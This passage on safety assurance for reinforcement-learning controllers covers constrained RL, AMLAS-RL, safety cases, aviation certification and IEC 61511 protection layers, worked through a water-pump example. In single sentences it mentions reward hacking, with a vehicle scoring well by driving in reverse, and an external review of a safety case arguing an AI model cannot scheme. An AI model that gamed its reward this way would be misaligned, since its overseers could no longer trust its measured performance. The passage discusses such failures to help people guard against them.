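For the thrifty policy this probability is 0.0005, so it passes if the company sets δ at one in 1,000 and fails if δ is one in 10,000. This version of the constraint is closest to the probabilistic thresholds in the AI Act, and it requires the company to state how often it will accept a failure. Wachi and colleagues note that the constraint is hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of bad steps instead. That number is never smaller than the probability of at least one bad step, so any policy that keeps it within δ also meets the original constraint. Here it is 12 times larger, so a limit of one in 1,000 would reject the thrifty policy even though it meets the original constraint.

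A hard limit allows no violations at any step:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[c_t = 0\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

The thrifty policy fails this test no matter how rare the fires are. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that hard limits can help designers, because policies that obey them are easy to find. For the tank, an obvious starting point is to run the pump at full speed whenever the level is near 40%.

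A limit guaranteed with probability 1 is still guaranteed only for a model of the plant. A burst main during a fire could empty any tank, and no policy can keep a tank within its limits if the pump is too weak. The safety argument therefore needs to state the conditions each hard limit depends on, such as a maximum outflow and a working pump. Training with a constraint also does not prove that the finished policy satisfies it, as shown by the pump controllers that violated their tank limits in use.

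### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Imrie and colleagues' method, AMLAS-RL, divides the work from hazards to deployment into six stages. It adapts an earlier method designed for supervised learning. Each stage produces part of the written argument and the evidence for it. They demonstrate the method on their simulated delivery vehicle.

In the first stage, the team sets the scope by describing the vehicle and its surroundings, studying the hazards and writing the safety requirements. On at least 60% of missions, the vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions. These thresholds suit a demonstration but would be too lax for a water supply.

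The second stage translates the requirements into terms that the engineers who train the policy can use. In this case the requirements change little because the policy controls the whole vehicle. In a plant where the policy only adjusts targets for a conventional controller, the engineers would have to work out how much of each requirement the policy can influence.

For supervised learning, the third stage produces data sets. AMLAS-RL replaces them with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification by a separate team. The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the policy, so they cannot tune the policy to it. The usual criteria for data apply to the simulator, which should be accurate, match the intended use, cover the operating domain, and give each kind of situation enough weight.

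In the fourth stage, the developers write the reward, train the policy and test it. In 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of missions, collided in 7.56% and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The developers passed the policy on, although with 1,000 trials the true success rate could easily be 58%.

A separate verification team carries out the fifth stage. Its 500 random trials gave similar results, as did a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour. The team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. Success dropped to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. The policy would have gone forward without these targeted trials. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans.

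Even the passing results do not show that every mission met the 20-step limit, because the tests report an average. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16, but a fifth of the missions would exceed the limit threefold. The demonstration thus replaces a limit on each mission with a limit on the average, and the paper does not discuss the change.

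The formulas need checking too. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative cost, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. Two labels are swapped in the formal version of the first requirement, so meeting it would take a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the software implemented both correctly. The same sign error in a live reward function would train the policy to cause harm.

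In the sixth stage, the team puts the policy into the full system and logs its errors as sequences of states. The team also looks for reward hacking, in which a policy scores well through unwanted behaviour. For instance, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its cargo. The policy in the example failed the fifth stage, so it did not reach this one.

Dearstyne and colleagues propose SAFE-RL, a framework that also aims to support a safety case for a learned controller through development, validation and deployment. They demonstrate it on three applications in small uncrewed aircraft, a broader trial than the one simulated vehicle used for AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL has the advantage of building on an established method, so a company that already uses AMLAS for its image-recognition systems could keep much of its process. Neither demonstration involves a plant or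 an emergency service.

### A safety case for the pump

The arguments from such a process become parts of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain turned to safety cases after a series of disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers how the design controls each hazard. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the evidence, such as the testers' competence. Operational arguments cover what staff must do once the system is running.

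For the pump controller, the top claim might be that the controller is acceptably safe for filling the town's tank in normal operation, when demand is within the tested range. A footnote would define "acceptably safe" as a maximum yearly chance of the tank falling below 30%, and that maximum would depend on the integrity level. A short version of the case could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
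|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the ways in which the controller could cause harm. | STPA records, written with operators and the fire brigade; past incident reports | Staff operate the plant as the procedures describe. |
| A tank at 30% holds enough water for a large fire. | The fire brigade's calculations; records of summer demand | No fire needs more water than the brigade allowed for. |
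| The policy keeps the tank at 40% or more in normal operation. | Tests by a separate team, including stuck sensors and high demand | The simulator matches the plant, and the plant runs the tested weights. |
| If the policy fails, a level switch starts a second pump in time. | Inspection and regular tests of the switch | The switch shares no sensor, software or power supply with the policy. |
| Operators can take over when they need to. | Timed drills; training records | A trained person is on duty and receives the alarm. |

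A reviewer should start with the assumptions column, because the top claim can be false even when all the evidence in the table is accurate. For example, if the switch and the policy read the same level sensor, one stuck reading defeats both.

Some researchers try to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in each part. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. In the pump case, a single percentage for the top claim would also hide the shared sensor.

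### Paper safety

In a notorious failure of a safety case, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he described how the military had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The engineers who worked on the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one.

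Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, argues more generally that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. They often begin after the design is finished, when changes are expensive. Learned controllers make this bias worse, because simulators can easily produce millions of hours of successful operation, and a long report on those hours looks rigorous.

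Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to keep them short, write them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and rename them "risk cases". In Hawkins's method, developers must list reasons why each level of the argument might be wrong and deal with them before writing the next. In his insulin pump example, this reveals an allergic reaction hazard that was missing from the original list. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and proposes a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

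Outside reviewers can also find weaknesses in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six part-time reviewers spent three months on a published safety case for an AI model and found new concerns serious enough to narrow the claims the case could support.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) advocate safety cases, but they concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the method's value is poor and that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They add that most safety activities have never been properly evaluated, and that the useful comparison is with alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards. Such standards hardly exist yet for learned controllers in plants. A safety case is a reasonable choice for now, provided that someone with no stake in the outcome has the time and authority to challenge it.

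### What lapses after a change

Even a sound safety case covers only one policy in one plant at one time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical AI systems, lists changes that can invalidate a safety case without any visible failure, including retraining, a replaced sensor, a firmware update and a new group of users. Each change requires an impact analysis to identify the claims that depended on what changed. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an approach that marks each part of the argument for reuse, rechecking or revision. An impact analysis for the pump controller might give these results.

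| Change | What lapses | What usually stands |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the policy. | Tests of the policy's behaviour; operators' sense of what it normally does | The 30% and 40% limits; inspections of the level switch |
| The pump wears or the company replaces it. | The 40% limit; the match between simulator and plant, and the tests that relied on it | The 30% limit; inspections of the switch, though perhaps not the level at which it acts |
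| The town grows or summers get hotter. | Both limits; the range of demand in the tests; possibly the hazard list | Evidence that the switch and the alarms work |

Retraining can shift every weight in the network, so an update meant to improve control on July evenings may also change how the controller behaves on January mornings. The whole set of behavioural tests has to be run again, unless the safety claim rests on an unchanged independent monitor. A better average score is not enough reason to install the update, since the thrifty policy also had a better average score.

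Pump wear is easier to overlook. If the pump delivers 120 cubic metres an hour instead of 150, a two-hour fire drains 160 cubic metres from the tank instead of 100, and the tank must start above 46% to stay above 30%. A policy that keeps the tank at 40% still meets the written requirement but no longer protects the town.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a simulated vehicle with a safety shield, a layer that overrides unsafe commands. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance, which doubles if the brakes lose half their force. The method links the shield to the engineering models of the vehicle, so a recorded change in the brakes triggers a recalculation. The learned policy has no formula to update, so engineers have to retrain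 it if its performance falls below set thresholds, and then measure its behaviour again.

This works only for changes that somebody records. A pump replacement comes with a work order, but new houses and hotter summers do not, so the company has to monitor the assumptions directly, for instance by comparing each week's peak demand with the highest demand in the tests. Hawkins advises restricting or even halting the system while engineers assess a challenge to its safety case. For the pump, the company could keep the tank fuller or return to the conventional controller during the assessment.

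## How aviation assures machine learning, and where reinforcement learning stands

In the safety case for the pump controller, the company had to decide how often the tank may run low and how much evidence is enough. Civil aviation sets both in advance, according to how bad a failure would be. Its standards bodies are now extending this system to neural networks, but their first standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples. Anyone who wants to apply aviation's method to reinforcement learning still has to adapt much of it themselves.

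### Assurance levels A to E

Engineers start by asking what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or gave a wrong output. The worst effect sets the function's development assurance level. ARP4754B, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, explains how to assign the levels. DO-178C, its counterpart for software, lists the objectives developers must meet at each level. The probabilities below apply to large airliners.

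| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 |
| C | Major: some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
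| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 |

Engineers calculate these probabilities mainly from the known failure rates of hardware. They don't assign such a rate to software, because a programming error is present in every copy of the program and takes effect whenever certain inputs occur, rather than at random. Testing also could not establish the rate for level A. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years. Aviation regulators therefore require more rigorous development as the severity rises, and accept this in place of a measured rate.

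At level D, developers mainly test the finished program against its high-level requirements. At level C, they must also check the source code against detailed requirements and show that their tests run every statement. Levels B and A add stricter forms of coverage and more checks by people who did not write the code. Since one test can give a neural network full coverage, a reviewer learns least about it from the objectives added at level C.

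The method depends on estimating severity correctly. Boeing underestimated the severity of a malfunction in a 737 MAX flight-control function, partly because it assumed that pilots would counter it within seconds.

On this scale the town's pump controller would probably be level B or A, because an empty tank during a fire could kill people. For conventional equipment, ARP4754B allows a lower level for one of two independent components that guard against the same failure, so a separate water-level switch might bring the controller down to C. It is less clear that a learned component would qualify for this reduction. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system.

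### The W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new or slightly disturbed inputs.

The process adds a second V to the V-shaped one that engineers use for conventional systems, making a W. In the first V, developers specify, train and check the model. In the second, they install it on the aircraft's computer and check it again. One example is a camera system that reads runway signs, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) lists among the few applications for which researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C.

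The developers begin by describing the system's requirements and operating domain. They might require it to read signs from 100 metres away, by day and by night, in rain but not in snow. Every later step depends on this description, but Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, found that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to write it, and they propose a set of tables to help. The developers also have to treat the network and the processing around it as a single unit, which EASA calls a machine learning constituent. If the software that crops each image cuts off the last digit of a sign, the system will misread the sign even if the network makes no errors.

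Next, the developers collect images, label each one with the correct reading and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to guide choices such as the size of the network, and the test set only for the final check. EASA's data objectives require the developers to define good data and then verify their data against that definition, including the accuracy of the labels. If the images include no wet signs at night, this verification should reveal the gap before training begins.

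Developers must document training well enough to trace any set of weights back to the data and settings that produced it. They have to qualify the training tools, or show that they work correctly, only if they rely on those tools as evidence of safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely on the tools as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model.

Developers then verify the model on the test set, measure its performance, add noise to the images, and derive a *generalisation bound*. This limits how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the ones in the test. Suppose the model misreads a fraction ê of n independent test images. A standard result says that, with probability 1 − δ, its true error rate e satisfies

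$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is about 0.012. A model that misreads 1% of the test signs therefore misreads at most 2.2% of new ones, provided the new signs come from the same mix of conditions as the test set.

The second V begins when the frozen model has to run on the aircraft. A network trained with 32-bit numbers may have to run on a small avionics processor that uses 8-bit numbers. Developers must document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on processors for neural networks, explains that the existing standards for software and electronic hardware still apply to this stage. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can tell whether the installed model still matches the trained one only after combining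 the software and the processor. Changing the processor later requires an impact analysis.

### What the standard and the proposed rules leave out

A joint standard from SAE International (ARP6983) and EUROCAE (ED-324) is also based on the W-shaped process. Their committee has existed since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only frozen models trained offline by supervised learning, and only up to level C. Applicants still have to assess the hazards first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is level A or B.

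The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the document as a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in the second issue. Before that, it aims to publish a report by 30 June 2027 on where the standard falls short for reinforcement learning. Given how long the first issue has taken, a standard that covers controllers trained this way could be years away.

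EASA has set similar limits for its first approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will accept only offline supervised learning, and will not accept learned components at level A or B. It also rules out models that keep learning in use, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In the meantime, regulators can handle individual products through special conditions, extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* sets out such a condition, on the grounds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

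EASA also grades AI by how much people hand over to it, on a scale separate from levels A to E. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person who decides, at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention as events unfold. The policy at Yokkaichi would have been at Level 1 while operators typed in its recommendations, and at Level 2 once it moved the valves under their supervision. It would be at Level 3 if the company left the control room empty at night.

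EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The rules turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and apply to supervised learning and to unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning later. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

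EASA has moved faster in its concept papers, which are guidance, not law. Issue 02, from March 2024, largely deferred reinforcement learning. On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and said a consolidation phase would follow, so the objectives for reinforcement learning are not yet settled.

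According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, developers in the first V of the new version manage scenarios as well as data, and must show that these are correct, complete and representative. For the pump controller, the scenarios would presumably be the simulated days on which the policy trains, including heatwaves, burst mains and fires. The post also describes a "net safety benefit": if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If emergency services adopted this idea, a dispatch policy that reliably shortened response times could qualify with less evidence than its worst possible error would otherwise require. The estimate of the benefit would then be part of the safety evidence, and most such estimates come from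 the same simulators in which the policy was trained.

### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA began with individual projects instead of a general framework. Its 2024 roadmap keeps the existing rules wherever they work, starts with low-criticality functions and expands from there. Where the rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant use a document called an issue paper to agree on the evidence required. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, goes further, recommending new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

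Collins Aerospace took the issue-paper route with a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs far more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a function that is level D because the pilot can ignore the suggestion. It submitted a white paper on the network's design and operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded this in an approved issue paper that applies to several types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger program did not reduce the requirements on the network. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

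The agreement shows that a regulator can accept a neural network without waiting for a new standard, but it is a weak precedent for learned controllers. Level D does not require structural coverage, so Collins could avoid the objectives that fit neural networks worst. The network also replaces an existing algorithm, so Collins could presumably compute the correct output for any input it wanted to test. A level B pump controller trained by reinforcement learning would have neither advantage.

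The FAA is concerned that the draft standard dwells on the development process and says too little about the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the finished model and show that the model meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- its expected error on new inputs
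- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

A careful process can still produce a bad model, which favours the FAA's approach. But tests cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, and evidence about the data and training gives some reason for confidence in the rest. Reinforcement learning strengthens both arguments. Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce policies that behave quite differently, so approving the process gives little assurance about a particular policy. Nearly all tests of that policy, however, take place in a simulator, and evidence about how engineers built and checked the simulator is needed to show whether good results can be trusted. An assessor of a learned controller needs both test results and evidence about the development process, and should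 be wary of an applicant who offers a great deal of one to make up for a lack of the other.

### From a dataset to a simulator

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes requirements for learned policies at four levels, from D to A. The level depends on how severe a failure could be and how much authority the policy has. The framework comes from Delft University of Technology, not a regulator, and its designers had not yet tried it on an application close to real use. It does specify what an applicant must examine when there is no dataset, namely the simulated environment, the simulated agent and the actions.

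For the pump controller, the environment is the tank, the pipes and the town's demand for water. Ribeiro and colleagues require the applicant to describe the uncertainties and disturbances in the real environment, the range of states that can occur, and how each action changes the state. Engineers can check part of this description against the plant's logs by running the simulator on a recorded day's demand and pump commands and comparing the simulated tank level with the recorded one. But this comparison cannot confirm the simulator's predictions at tank levels the operators never allowed.

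Developers also have to measure coverage differently in reinforcement learning. With runway signs, they can count the images for each kind of weather before training starts. A policy's own actions determine which states it visits, so developers have to count again in the trained policy's runs and add tests that start in states it rarely reaches. The training, development and verification plans that Imrie and colleagues use in AMLAS-RL serve the same purpose as the three sets of images, provided each plan lists the starting states and disturbances as well as the number of runs.

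Ribeiro and colleagues use "agent" to mean the thing that the policy controls, here the pump. The policy learns what the simulated pump can do and how quickly it responds, and its decisions are still based on this after the real pump has worn. From level B upwards, Ribeiro and colleagues require a safeguard that detects when the agent is not performing as expected and limits the policy's control. The water company could detect the wear by comparing the measured flow with the flow expected at each speed.

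### From a label to a requirement

In supervised learning, labels are used both to train the model and to check whether its answers are right. In reinforcement learning, the reward replaces labels in training but not in testing. A tester who used the reward as a label would have approved the thrifty policy, which let the tank sink to 35% every evening. Testers instead need requirements that come from the hazard analysis and apply to whole sequences of actions. The first characteristic on the FAA's list, the match between actual and expected outputs, has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning unless some other method can supply the expected outputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have expected outputs because they compress a table that already holds an answer for every listed situation.

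Ribeiro and colleagues ask for two analyses in place of a comparison with labels. One maps states to actions and checks that no state leads to a forbidden action. The other follows sequences of actions to see where they end. They warn that a policy may pass through a temporary "bad" state because it expects a good one later, as the thrifty policy does. Their rules treat this differently by level:

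| Level | Simulated environment | Actions | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | The applicant declares that it fairly represents the real one. | The policy takes no forbidden actions in the most common states. | The applicant declares that existing functions still work. |
| C | The applicant proves a good degree of similarity. | An analysis of sequences also finds no forbidden actions in expected use. | The applicant repeats extensive robustness tests. |
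| B | The applicant identifies, represents and tests the main uncertainties. | The policy also avoids temporary bad states. | The policy needs a new certification. |
| A | The policy trains in a safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, and tests cover all ranges of uncertainty. | Safeguards and contingency plans also cover undesirable actions. | Any change, including retraining, needs a new certification. |

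The thrifty policy would pass at level C, because letting the tank fall to 35% is not a forbidden action. It would fail at level B if the company had listed anything below 40% as a bad state. So the outcome depends on both the hazard analysis and the severity assessment that sets the controller's level.

The table also doesn't quantify phrases such as "a good degree of similarity", so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same simulator. At level D, a company can submit declarations instead of evidence on two of the three points. This may be tolerable when an operator can compensate for any mistake, but the company has an incentive to judge its own simulator favorably.

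At levels B and A, Ribeiro and colleagues expect an analysis of every state and action if the policy is simple enough to write out as a table. They would restrict a neural network to combinations of state and action that testers have tried. With continuous sensor readings, hardly any exact combination occurs twice, so this rule needs a definition of "close enough", which the framework does not supply.

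One solution is to give the policy fewer, coarser inputs. If the pump controller receives only the tank level to the nearest percent, the time to the nearest quarter of an hour and the electricity price in 50 bands, there are about 480,000 possible inputs. A computer can list the policy's action for every one of them, even if the policy is a neural network, although the list doesn't show how the plant will respond. The research controller with 103 measurements may pump more efficiently, but it has too many possible inputs to list.

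A developer might also try to avoid the limits of the draft standard by training a second network to copy a policy that came from reinforcement learning. The standard would cover the copy because it was trained by offline supervised learning. But the training labels would be the first policy's choices, so a faithful copy of the thrifty policy would score close to 100%. The objective on accurate labels should prevent this, because the developer would still have to solve the original problem of showing that those choices were right.

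### From a test error to a failure rate in the plant

The bound for runway signs relied on independent test images. But each step in a simulated day depends on the one before, so the natural unit for testing the pump controller is the whole day. If testers run 300,000 independent simulated days and the tank never falls below 30%, they can be 95% confident that the policy fails on fewer than one simulated day in 100,000.

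The town needs a bound for real days, which adds another term. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the plant give to any event in the next step, whatever the state and action. If both start the day in the same way and the day has T steps, the chances of failure in the plant and in the simulator satisfy

$$p_{\text{plant}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{T}$$

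A day has 96 steps of 15 minutes, so even if ε is only 0.001, the added term is about 0.092. A controller could therefore run for 300,000 simulated days without failure and still fail on 9% of real ones. This is the worst case, in which every mismatch pushes the tank towards empty, and the true figure would usually be far lower. Only better evidence about the simulator can reduce the added term, however many days are simulated.

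Such evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose the simulator never produces a certain event, such as two valves sticking at the same time. To be 95% confident that this happens in the plant less than once in 100,000 steps, the company would need 300,000 recorded steps without it, or more than eight years of logs. For failures that could kill people, a statistical bound from simulation is therefore not enough by itself to show that a controller is safe. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise require safeguards against rare events, in addition to robustness tests, from level B upwards.

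Checks on the target hardware also change. For runway signs, engineers can run the same images through the trained and the installed network and compare the readings. With a controller, a small difference in output alters the next state, and therefore the next decision. Suppose converting the network to 8-bit numbers lowers the pump's delivery by 1%, or 1.5 cubic metres an hour. Unless the policy compensated for the falling level, the tank would receive 36 cubic metres less over a day of continuous pumping, which is more than a third of the margin between the 40% and 30% limits. Engineers therefore need to run the installed controller against the simulated plant for whole days, as well as compare single outputs.

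EASA also expects the people who use a system to get enough explanation to act on its output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case about a frozen policy that recommends instructions for aircraft, suggests one source of such explanation. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates how much future reward to expect, and the display can show that estimate to the supervising air traffic controller as a sign of confidence. Assessors should treat the estimate with caution because it comes from the same training as the policy, and Zhan and colleagues had to guard against estimates that were too high outside the recorded data. The display might therefore show too much confidence in situations that the recorded data doesn't cover, where the supervisor has most reason to doubt it.

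An operator outside aviation may care as much about the cost of repeating all this as about the difficulty of doing it once. Under Ribeiro and colleagues' rules, a water company that retrained a level B controller every spring would need a new certification each time. This is another reason to focus most of the evidence on protection that does not change when the policy does.

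## How process plants separate control from protection

A chemical plant has one set of equipment to run the process and another to stop it when something goes wrong, because engineers do not trust the first set to do both jobs. This separation is older than learned controllers but suits them, because a company can install one without first proving that it will never issue a dangerous command. But the protection has limited capacity, and a learned controller may trigger it more often than the controller it replaces.

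### The layers around a pressure vessel

Suppose a plant uses steam to heat a liquid in a closed vessel, and too much steam could burst the vessel. The *basic process control system* measures the pressure and adjusts the steam valve to keep the pressure near its target. A learned controller belongs in this layer, whether it moves the valve itself or only sets the target. If the pressure climbs too high, an alarm sounds, and an operator may have time to close the valve by hand.

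A *safety instrumented system* cuts off the steam at a higher pressure, called the trip point. It has its own sensor, its own valve and a small dedicated computer called a logic solver. If this system fails, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and vents the vessel without electricity or software. The safety consultancy Kenexis describes further layers, such as water sprays and the fire brigade, that limit the harm once the contents have escaped.

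The main standard for these systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) lets companies either build the control system to the standard's own safety requirements or keep it separate enough that it cannot compromise the protection. Nearly all companies choose separation. A second edition in 2016 changed some of the details.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), India's word-for-word adoption of the accompanying guidance, explains the reasons for separation. Separation limits the damage that control faults can do, and it lets engineers change the control system without reassessing the protection each time. This is useful to a company that retrains its policy every spring.

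The protection also has to override the controller whenever the two conflict. If they share a steam valve, the guidance recommends that the protection cut off the power supply at the valve itself, so that the valve closes regardless of the controller's signal. The process then normally stays shut down until a person resets it.

A steam valve can have a spring that closes it when the power fails. The town's water tank is harder to protect, because its level switch has to start a second pump, which needs electricity. For equipment that does not go to a safe state when it loses power, the IEC requires a way to detect the loss and a backup supply, such as a battery.

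### Four safety integrity levels

Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The scale comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. A level applies to a complete function, from sensor to valve, not to a sensor alone. The instrument maker PR electronics lists the standard failure figures shown below.

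| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | Continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | The same rate in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | One in 1,100 to 11,000 years |
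| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 to 1 in 100,000,000 | One in 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The low-demand figures are for functions that are rarely needed, like the steam cut-off. Faults in the cut-off stay hidden until the plant needs it or technicians carry out a *proof test* to check that it still works. Suppose the cut-off develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A fault then lasts about six months on average before a test reveals it, so the cut-off is broken about 1% of the time and fails about 1 in every 100 times the plant needs it.

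This reasoning doesn't work when the plant needs the cut-off often. Multiplying 20 demands a year by a 1 in 100 chance of failure gives an accident every five years, even though the cut-off breaks only once in 50 years. At that demand rate, the accident rate depends on how often the cut-off breaks, because the next demand will arrive within weeks. The guidance suggests using the continuous figures when demands exceed about one a year.

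SIL 4 functions are rare in process plants. IEC tells companies to avoid them where they reasonably can, by redesigning the process or adding another layer of protection, because that level of performance is hard to achieve and even harder to maintain.

An ordinary control system has no SIL, and IEC 61511 limits how reliable a company may assume it to be. When the company estimates how often control failures will require the protection system to act, it must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. SIL 1 starts at the same rate in continuous operation, so a company that assumed a lower rate would be claiming the performance of a safety system without having built one. Kenexis says the sentence that sets this limit is probably the most argued-over in the standard.

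The figure is the lowest failure rate that may be assumed, and it does not justify assuming that a learned controller will fail only once in 11 years. A learned controller can also cause a demand on the protection system when nothing has failed, by running the vessel too close to the trip point.

### The same vessel with two controllers

Suppose the company will accept one burst vessel in 100,000 years, the existing controller lets the pressure reach the trip point once a decade, and the relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. If the steam cut-off and the relief valve fail independently, the cut-off can fail no more than 1 time in 100 when it is needed.

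Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* gives the basic rule: divide the tolerable accident rate h by the demand rate d. Here the relief valve stops most of the remaining accidents, so its failure probability r goes into the divisor as well:

$$\text{PFD} \le \frac{h}{d \times r} = \frac{0.00001}{0.1 \times 0.01} = 0.01$$

PFD is the probability that the cut-off fails on demand, so the cut-off may fail at most 1 time in 100 demands. The company then installs a learned controller that saves steam by running the vessel closer to its limit, and the pressure now reaches the trip point once a year. The same formula gives a maximum PFD of 0.001, or 1 failure in 1,000 demands.

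| | Existing controller | Learned controller, better cut-off | Learned controller, same cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off fails | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 100 |
| Relief valve fails | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 100 |
| Vessel bursts | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10,000 years |

If the company does not change the cut-off, the vessel is ten times as likely to burst as before, even though every layer of protection works as well as it did. The layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, and the calculation leaves out the operator's response to the alarm because that response may come too late.

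Both limits on the cut-off fall on a boundary between levels, so to have any margin the company would order a SIL 2 function for the existing controller and a SIL 3 function for the learned one. Under the 2003 edition, SIL 2 normally requires sensors and valves that still work after one dangerous fault, and SIL 3 requires ones that still work after two. The learned controller would therefore normally need a third sensor and a third valve, and the steam savings would have to cover their cost.

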